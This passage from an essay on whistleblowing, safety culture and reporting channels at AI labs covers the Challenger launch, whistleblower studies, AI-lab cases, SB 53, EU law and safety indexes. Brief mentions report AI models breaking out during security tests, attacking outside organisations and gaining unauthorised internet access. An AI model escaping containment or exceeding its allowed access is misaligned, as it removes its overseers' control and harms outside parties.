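Incentives and values may also matter in different cases. Killingsworth describes a study by Feldman and Lobel (2010) of whether people would report violations. When a violation offended people's values, many would report it and incentives made little difference. Incentives made a substantial difference when the violation didn't offend them. An odd test score late at night is unlikely to outrage anyone, so a lab may need a rule to get it reported, at least until its researchers have learned to take such scores seriously. Rules also depend on people's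 values. A second lawyer's signature, one of Regan's examples, protects a law firm only if that lawyer is willing to refuse to sign.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the two approaches strengthen each other more often than they substitute for each other. In Tyler and Blader's second study, the expected chance of detection predicted rule-following even after accounting for legitimacy and shared values, which also predicted it after accounting for detection. The investment advisers who behaved better after studying more ethics worked under a regulator that could take away their licences.

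But these studies can't separate a company's values from the way it enforces its rules. Leaders who care about ethics probably write better rules, apply them more fairly and attract people who would have behaved well anywhere. An employee who calls the company fair may be thinking of how it punishes people. To separate the effects, a company would have to assign teams at random to a values programme, audits, both or neither, and then count the problems each group concealed.

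## Who speaks up about danger, and what happens to them

Reporting an odd test score is easy when managers want to hear about it. If they decide to launch anyway, the researcher has to drop the matter or keep objecting to people who control their pay. Someone who keeps objecting may become a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Studies of ethics training rarely follow participants to that point, but there is a detailed record of what several engineers did the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch.

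### The night before Challenger

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, examined a set that had flown in January 1985 on the coldest launch so far. The joints had been at about 53°F, and gas had blown past the first ring in two of them. Boisjoly suspected that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal the gap in time. That July he warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that without urgent work on the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". Thiokol set up a team, but Boisjoly complained that it couldn't get the help it needed.

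On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 18°F overnight. Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA that evening. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, explained why the rings might fail, and Lund recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that the evidence was inconclusive, because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA manager said that the recommendation appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against it.

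Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson went through the evidence again, with photographs, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then voted to launch, without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so his boss in Utah signed it. The NASA officials with the final say never heard about the argument. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

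The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. When engineers first found damaged O-rings, which the design didn't allow for, they studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, partly because each joint had a second ring. The next flight landed safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. They then came to expect similar damage, so only worse damage would alarm them. Thiokol's engineers took part in this too, by vouching for earlier flights.

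In Vaughan's account, the managers didn't knowingly break rules the night before the launch. They asked for the numerical evidence NASA expected for any technical argument, and the engineers didn't have enough of it. This account explains well how conscientious people came to accept damaged seals, but it is weaker on the final vote. Boisjoly told the commission that engineers normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it wasn't.

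The evidence was stronger than it looked in the meeting. All four earlier launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a one in 300 chance that the four coldest launches were all among the seven with damage. But the discussion focused on the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. Boisjoly later co-wrote a paper arguing that the engineers hadn't had the data for a full comparison.

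Formation achieved a lot at Thiokol. Engineers noticed the problem, worked out a cause, argued with their bosses twice in one evening and, in McDonald's case, refused to sign. More training in courage would probably have added little. But their training didn't give them a vote, and it didn't keep Lund, also an engineer, on their side after Mason asked him to think as a manager. A rule against anyone else signing in McDonald's place would have made his refusal binding.

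We remember both Boisjoly and Stanislav Petrov, who faced the false missile alarm, because they were right. If any engineer could have stopped any launch, the shuttle might have flown very rarely, so a lab has to choose which objections are decisive.

Boisjoly and McDonald both told the commission what had happened. Thiokol moved McDonald out of his job, but after members of Congress threatened its contracts, it put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who went on sick leave and never returned to the company. NASA fixed the joint, but it later treated foam strikes on the shuttle as routine in much the same way, and in 2003 it lost Columbia and another seven astronauts.

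### Who blows the whistle

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis of 26 samples with 18,781 people. It examines how whistleblowing is related to personal traits, the workplace and the kind of wrongdoing. All three were more strongly related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they actually did. Retaliation seemed to depend mainly on circumstances, such as whether managers supported the whistleblower.

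A lab therefore can't identify its future whistleblowers by asking applicants what they would do. Character may still matter, since a single rare act is harder to predict than an answer on a seven-point scale, whatever causes the act. People who have reported something have also seen real wrongdoing, while survey respondents often react to an invented case, with no boss to fear.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. When someone other than the company exposed the fraud, it was an employee in 17% of cases, an auditor in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, in 7%. In 82% of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their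 job significantly changed.

Money made a difference. Under US law, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, because the government pays many of the bills, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, since health care differs from other industries in many ways. But the gap is evidence against the worry that paying whistleblowers crowds out their moral motives. Although a small fine can lead parents to see lateness as something they can buy cheaply, a large reward can let employees afford to report fraud when they already feel they should.

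Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and would lose two years' pay if a lab forced them out for speaking up. At an 82% risk of being forced out, the expected cost is $820,000, which conscience alone would have to outweigh. The risk is probably lower for someone who reports a problem internally, because the 82% comes from people who publicly exposed major frauds. But even at a tenth of that risk, the expected cost is $82,000, more than many people would pay to be cautious about an ambiguous score.

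The laws on AI don't offer whistleblowers rewards. A reward of 15% of California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $150,000, which wouldn't cover the researcher's expected loss. The same share of a $300 million EU fine would be $45 million. A payment that size could tempt people to go to the regulator without telling their managers, or to wait until a violation became serious enough to bring a large fine. The SEC's record is reassuring on the first point. About three-quarters of the people it has paid for reporting financial wrongdoing first raised the matter inside their companies.

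### Gebru, Kokotajlo and the right to warn

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google. With colleagues inside and outside the company, she wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and the energy they use. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and didn't meet the company's standard for publication.

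About 7,000 people signed a protest letter, members of Congress questioned Google, and the company reorganised its work on AI ethics. The paper appeared anyway in 2021. A ban on retaliation would have been hard to apply, because the two sides disagreed about whether Google had dismissed her and whether its review of the paper was ordinary quality control. Google had hired someone who took these risks seriously, but executives could still decide which of her findings the company would publish.

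Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern in such cases. A company sets up an idealistic team and supports it for a while. Executives then lose interest as commercial pressure grows, some team members speak out, and the company breaks up the team, saying that its work is now everybody's job.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. He refused, risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. After press reports that May, OpenAI dropped the requirement. It also released former employees from their promises, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them, according to AIWI. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements and said it wouldn't enforce existing ones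 against people who raised safety concerns.

Kokotajlo did what supporters of formation would hope for, but the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, according to a post on the forum LessWrong cited by AIWI. Many of them may have had nothing critical to say, but any who did had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Dropping the clause made it easier for all of them to speak, whereas a lab that relied on character would need each of them to risk a large amount of money.

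In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because many of the risks they feared didn't involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate public warnings when other channels had failed. Seven signed by name, and of those only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company.

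The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to a whistleblower's reward (summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). If so, the agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators, the channel that does the least harm to a company's secrets.

### Six names and sixteen anonymous cases

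AIWI has since published 22 case studies. Six are about named people, including Gebru and Kokotajlo. The other four are below.

| Person and company | Concern | What happened to the person | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Resigned after about a month of seeking answers | Google ended the project |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Product safety, including the Autopilot feature | Faced surveillance and sanctions; won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed | Contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles |
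| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm from the company's products, which it had concealed | Left, then testified publicly | Influenced online safety laws in the EU and UK |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexualised pictures from an image generator | Still works there | Microsoft updated the safety features |

Four of the six, including Gebru, raised their concerns inside the company before going further. Three later founded organisations that work on AI accountability. Speaking up didn't ruin most of these people, although a well-known researcher can recover from losing a job more easily than a service technician.

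AIWI started with more than 70 cases and chose those most closely related to AI safety or the leading AI companies. It used public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but didn't contact the companies. Its headline finding is that every named case affected the company. This shows less than it seems to, because AIWI counts public scrutiny as an effect and could only find cases that had become public. It would miss cases where a manager quietly suppressed a researcher's warning or fixed the problem.

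The claims about legislation are also uncertain, because AIWI says on one page that Kokotajlo and the letter significantly influenced California's SB 53 but says in its newsletter that the direct link is unknown.

Insiders spoke to journalists in the 16 anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026. Some said OpenAI had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions rather than the ones it released. More than 30 current and former xAI workers said its chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material. If the OpenAI account is accurate, the researcher in the launch-eve case is in a familiar position, with no time for a rerun because someone has already shortened the schedule.

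OpenAI accounts for six of these cases and xAI for five, but this doesn't show that their staff are more worried, since journalists may have better contacts there. AIWI also says anonymous reports are now far outpacing named ones. That trend is uncertain because AIWI compares a year of press stories with six people it selected from a longer period, but staff have an obvious reason to prefer anonymity. In one of the cases, insiders said OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages and email, and used it to find which employees had access to leaked information.

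### What the law protects

California and the EU now protect some people who report dangers from AI, and a bill in Congress would go further in some respects.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblowing Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a violation through work, including contractors and former staff, if EU law governs the relationship | People who work on AI |
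| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues who can deal with it | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |

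SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. A researcher who runs dangerous-capability tests probably qualifies, but a product engineer who happens to see the score may not, and a contractor does not. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but only when they report legal violations.

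Even the researcher might struggle to show that one odd score is a specific and substantial danger. They would have a stronger claim to legal protection if the lab's safety framework promised to review such scores, because ignoring one would then violate SB 53, and the law protects people who report violations. So when a lab promises little, its staff can safely report less.

The law is better on proof. An employee has to show that the report probably contributed to their punishment. The California Legislature's text then requires the lab to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. This matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. When OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026 after she objected to a product launch, it gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. However, the rule could make a lab reluctant to dismiss someone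 who is bad at the job but has filed a report.

SB 53 also requires large labs to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, give each person who uses it monthly updates on what the lab has done, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Directors don't see reports that accuse them of wrongdoing. A channel like this could have helped Thiokol's engineers in the summer of 1985, when months remained to fix the joint, but not on the night before the launch.

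The EU's directive covers more people. In their guide to it, Koivula and Koch explain that staff can report through the company's channel or go straight to a public authority. They can also go public if nobody has acted properly within three months, if they reasonably believe there is imminent danger, or if they have good reason to fear retaliation for reporting to the authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people submit documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

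The main gap is in California, where much frontier AI work takes place. A researcher there on an ordinary American contract can use the Commission's tool but can't count on the directive for protection if their employer finds out. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. EU countries have written the directive into national law differently, so people in two EU offices of the same lab may not have the same protection.

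The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has sponsors from both parties. Its most important feature is that it would protect employees who warn of a danger even if the danger is neither illegal nor catastrophic. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of an employee who foresees that a model will break out during a security test, as happened before the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether current federal law would protect that employee for warning the government. The bill would, if the employee reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, and workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay.

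The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. That month Senator Chuck Grassley, who sponsored the bill, and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, with explicit coverage for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft law on AI contains its own version of these protections. Even Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblowers (Koch founded AIWI), say the proposals leave significant gaps.

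These laws mostly help researchers after they have been punished for speaking up. A researcher who reports a danger the night before a launch and is fired for it may win their job back two years later, but the model will have launched the next morning. None of the laws requires the person who receives the warning to pause the launch while they investigate. A lab could create that duty itself, which would make the researcher's choice easier because one report would be enough to pause the launch.

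### Company policies and the case for secrecy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff can report anonymously or go to an outside authority without telling the company first. But the policy treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. OpenAI investigates reports of fraud and normally updates the person who raised the concern within 30 days. If someone reports an unsafe model, the company reviews whether the right people made the decision with enough information. This review has no fixed deadline, though OpenAI promises to say when it is over.

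This makes some sense because experts can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, and it would be unfair to investigate a colleague for making a judgement call. But the policy also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate, and if so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Thiokol's managers could easily have believed that their decision passed that test, since they had debated it for hours.

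Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says it covers suspected violations of the company's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy doesn't cover a danger that involves no violation of that framework. However, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety concerns. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hadn't published their policies when OpenAI revised its own in January 2026, according to AIWI.

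In a 2025 Future of Life Institute questionnaire, xAI said nothing in its agreements could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. It also said that it had no anonymous reporting and that managers had to approve an investigation before it could start. Those limits might matter more to an employee worried about a manager than the wording of the agreements. SB 53 later required an anonymous channel, so xAI's arrangements may have changed.

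Companies have reasons to want confidentiality. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, The Information reports. Anthropic did support one such law, SB 53, according to the California State Assembly, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted changes. Some secrets also protect the public. A report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain instructions that the lab wants to keep from spreading, and details of a security flaw could help someone steal the model.

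These are good reasons to keep test results out of the newspapers but much weaker reasons to keep them from a regulator. California exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and the EU directive protects the disclosure of trade secrets only when it is necessary to expose a violation and in the public interest. A company might still worry that an official who reads its secrets will later work for a rival, which is plausible when so few people have the expertise. Banning officials from using what they learned would address that worry more directly than keeping them uninformed.

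OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and SB 53 doesn't protect them. Yet all 16 of AIWI's anonymous cases reached the public through journalists. Some of those insiders may have wanted publicity, and others may not have known of another channel or trusted it. A lab that wants fewer leaks could publish how many safety concerns its staff raised each year, how long it took to answer them and how often it changed a decision as a result. These figures would reveal no trade secrets and would give a worried researcher some evidence that reporting internally is worth the risk.

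## What surveys and outside assessments find inside AI labs

Labs publish very little about how they handle their staff's safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, gave none of them any points for measuring how well their own reporting systems work. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on labs' public promises and what their staff say, and little of this evidence shows what anyone did.

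### Workshops, dialogues and interviews

Google has tried to form its staff by running more than 50 workshops over two years to develop "moral imagination", the ability to see that one's own view of a decision is limited and to imagine others. Engineering and product teams discussed the values behind their products and played out effects those products might have in future. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* and argue that it complements ethics reviews and compliance checks. The paper shows that a large company can run such workshops. It doesn't compare what these teams later built with what other teams built, so it doesn't show that the workshops change the company's products.

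Wilders and colleagues studied a single session, the structured discussion of Hagendorff's virtues at a Dutch bank. Four data scientists, two legal specialists and a compliance and ethics expert spent about two and a half hours discussing how far they wanted a machine to go in tracking down crime. An outside facilitator asked each of them to describe an experience from their work, and the group then imagined themselves in one colleague's position.

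The researchers analysed a note-taker's minutes of what people said. They conclude that the method strengthens fortitude, but the seven volunteers didn't have to resist pressure from a boss or a deadline during the session. A better test would be to ask them a year later whether they had objected to anything at work since then, and what happened when they did.

Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, interviewed 30 employees of five UK technology businesses, from a multinational internet provider to a small start-up. They concluded that a company's values can encourage moral conduct if the company acts on them and people believe in them. But their only evidence about conduct was what the employees told them. They also recruited the companies through directors and human resources staff, who would probably have been less willing to take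 part if their company's culture embarrassed them.

Maile and colleagues complain that Anthropic's 23-page safety framework barely discusses values. That would be a serious gap if the framework were meant to form people. But outsiders can much more easily check whether a lab ran a test it had promised than whether it holds a value.

Moral imagination may also be of little use to an engineer who already has a concern and can't get anyone to act on it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. Some couldn't risk losing their income or their right to stay in the country, and employers' incentives often worked against them.

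This study also relies on volunteers' accounts of themselves, so it can't show how common the problem is. It does identify a limit of teaching people to notice problems. A workshop might help the researcher on the eve of a launch see sooner that the odd score matters, but it wouldn't give them the authority to postpone the launch.

### Scoring what labs promise

Safety frameworks are easier to assess because anyone can read them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework was scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that it didn't mention the subject. Saying that the company "may" do something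 scored lower than saying that it "will".

The criteria fall into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Some criteria count for more than others within an area, but the four areas count equally. Anthropic's overall score, for example, is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%

That was the highest of the 12 scores. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard is deliberately demanding, but a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better by adopting what other frameworks already include.

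One criterion covers risk culture, including training and whether staff think about risk in their daily work. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. The chip company NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory information security training, and xAI got 50% for saying it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. These measures are weak evidence about a lab's culture, because a lab could train everyone to spot suspicious emails and still have a testing team that treats every launch date as fixed.

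Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on speaking up, with 90% each. Both promise a way to report concerns anonymously, and Anthropic also promises not to impose agreements that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues write that the other eight companies scored 10% or lower, but they also give OpenAI, one of the eight, 25%, so at most seven did. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's score.

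A lab can score well and still have poor whistleblowing arrangements. xAI earned its 75% by promising to protect whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats. The Future of Life Institute compared what xAI had disclosed with 29 features of a good whistleblowing policy and gave xAI an average of one out of ten. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored documents rather than practice, so they may underrate a careful lab that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a summary of its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them.

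### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the grades overall and in the two areas most relevant to safety culture.

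| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its experts share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's questionnaire, so some of the low grades may partly reflect a lack of information. A reader who thinks the institute exaggerates the dangers could reasonably ignore the difference between a C and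 a D and still consider the facts behind the grades.

Those facts include little about culture. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it may undervalue safety culture because it concentrates on practices it can document. Its idea of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It doesn't cite such a survey for any of the nine companies, so the experts had to rely on policies and publicly known cases.

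Meta's whistleblowing policy scored nearly as well as OpenAI's, but the reported cases counted against it. The company was enforcing an agreement that bars a former director from criticising it, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute found no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the experts disagreed about how to interpret that.

### Rules that gave way and rules that held

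The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers. Anthropic removed its promise from its framework in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if other leading companies, including some in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

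A reasonable argument supports such conditions. In the two-lab game, a careful lab facing a fast rival got the worst result, and its caution didn't slow the rival down. It may be that no lab would keep a promise to pause alone, in which case withdrawing the promise is more honest than leaving it in place for show. Anthropic also explained its change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with changes that other companies made without clear reasons.

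Judging risk against competitors lets small increases compound. Suppose a rule allows each launch to add up to 10% to the risk that existing models already pose. Eight launches that use the full allowance would more than double the total risk (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without breaking the rule.

A less noticeable way to weaken a rule is to make it vaguer. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that could review safety decisions, but a later version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI may have had other reasons, but the sequence is uncomfortably close to Silicon Valley Bank's response to its own stress test. It also forms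 people, because a researcher who sees a threshold disappear after a model exceeds it will probably take the next one less seriously, whatever the lab teaches new staff.

Labs have also kept to their rules when doing so disrupted their plans. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

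The shelved launch is better evidence about OpenAI's culture than anything in its framework, because someone there gave up a launch date over a test result. But it is only one launch, and it came after OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face that summer, when another accident would have been especially damaging. Fear of regulators and bad publicity could therefore explain the decision just as well as the staff's values. Outsiders are also much more likely to hear about a launch that a lab cancels than about one that goes ahead despite a worrying result.

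In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, objecting to uses in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Future of Life Institute also describes an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company can keep a rule at great expense even though the rule covers very little of what people worry about.

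### What staff tell outsiders

Employees are better placed than outsiders to know which rules people follow on an ordinary working day, so several groups have asked them. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, describes an early attempt by the company Gladstone AI, which spoke to more than 200 experts for a report commissioned by the US State Department. They included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person said their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another feared that their lab couldn't stop a highly capable system from escaping its control. That fear looks more reasonable now that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models attacked outside organisations during tests.

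It is unclear how many of the 200 worked at labs. Gladstone's chief executive called the project a clearing house for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Researchers who were content had less reason to get in touch. The interviews are a useful record of what some insiders feared in 2024, but they can't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

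Newer journalism has the same limit. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that AI's power was outrunning human control dangerously fast. Even if all of them work at the two labs, they are a tiny share of the staff.

The best-known recent survey doesn't fill this gap. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Of those asked why, 42% feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity. The figures come from Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. The survey's sample size and recruitment method are unknown, and "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked at a frontier lab.

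The question is also too broad. It covers concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. It also covers any time a person has ever kept quiet. If each person had a 1% chance of staying silent about a concern at each meeting, about 82% would have done so at least once after 171 meetings (1 − 0.99¹⁷¹ ≈ 0.82). An 82% result could therefore come from a frightened workforce or a fairly open one.

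A more careful survey is under way. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer questions about what stops people from speaking up, which reporting channels they know of and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

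It is hard for the survey to protect respondents while also checking who they are. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI tries to screen out impostors by asking questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looking for contradictory replies. It promises not to collect metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This might deter the nervous employees it most needs to hear from. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to know about a whistleblowing charity and answer its questions. The results could still help identify obstacles to reporting, since someone who tried to report a problem and failed can explain where the process broke down.

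### What a sound lab survey would need

The first requirement is a known sample. Suppose a lab surveys all 1,000 of its technical staff, 400 reply, and 320 of those (80%) say they can raise concerns without fear. The share among all staff could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the 600 who didn't reply would have agreed, to 92%, if all of them would have. The lab therefore can't tell whether it has met the Future of Life Institute's 70% standard. If 900 had replied and 80% had agreed, the share would be between 72% and 82%, and the lab would know it had met the standard.

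A lab is unlikely to get 900 honest replies if managers can see who wrote what. A university could send each person a single-use link, keep the answers and give the lab only group totals. The groups should be small enough to show differences between teams.

Surveys should use questions that researchers have already tested. Amy Edmondson's 1999 questionnaire on psychological safety, for example, includes an item on whether a team holds mistakes against the people who make them. A lab could add questions about recent events, like the one in the survey of doctors about the latest unfit colleague they knew of. "In the past three months, did you see a test result you couldn't explain, and whom did you tell?" is much harder to answer with a general impression than "Do you feel safe raising concerns?"

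The lab should then repeat the survey with the same questions, including once soon after a major launch. It would also need to count departures, because the share of staff who feel safe speaking up can rise without anyone changing their mind. If 60 of 100 people feel safe speaking up and 20 of the other 40 resign, the share rises from 60% to 75%.

Finally, someone has to compare survey answers with what staff did, because staff may flatter their employer when a good result helps the lab under the EU's Code of Practice. A lab could check for this by planting the same ten faults in each testing team's code. If teams that say they feel safe report eight faults and the others report four, the survey reflects a real difference in how teams behave. If both report six, the survey is a poor guide to which teams will report a problem.

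## What resignations and staff protest show

Surveys of lab staff are so weak that people who want to know what a lab is like inside often look at who quits. A resignation is better evidence than a questionnaire in one respect, because the person acted, usually giving something up to do so. But it mainly shows what that person thought of the company, and they could be wrong.

Resignations also don't show how many warnings worked. Suppose staff at each of two labs raise 40 serious concerns in a year. Managers at the first lab act on 38, and the two people they ignored resign in public. Managers at the second act on none, and two people resign in public while the other 38 stay quiet. Outsiders see two resignation letters from each lab. No lab publishes how many concerns its managers acted on, so outsiders can't tell from a letter which kind of lab it came from. They can learn more by asking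 what the writer was in a position to see and whether anyone else could check it.

### Leike, Sharma and Hitzig

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Lawfare quotes Leike as saying that the team had been "struggling for compute" in recent months. OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, had left. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

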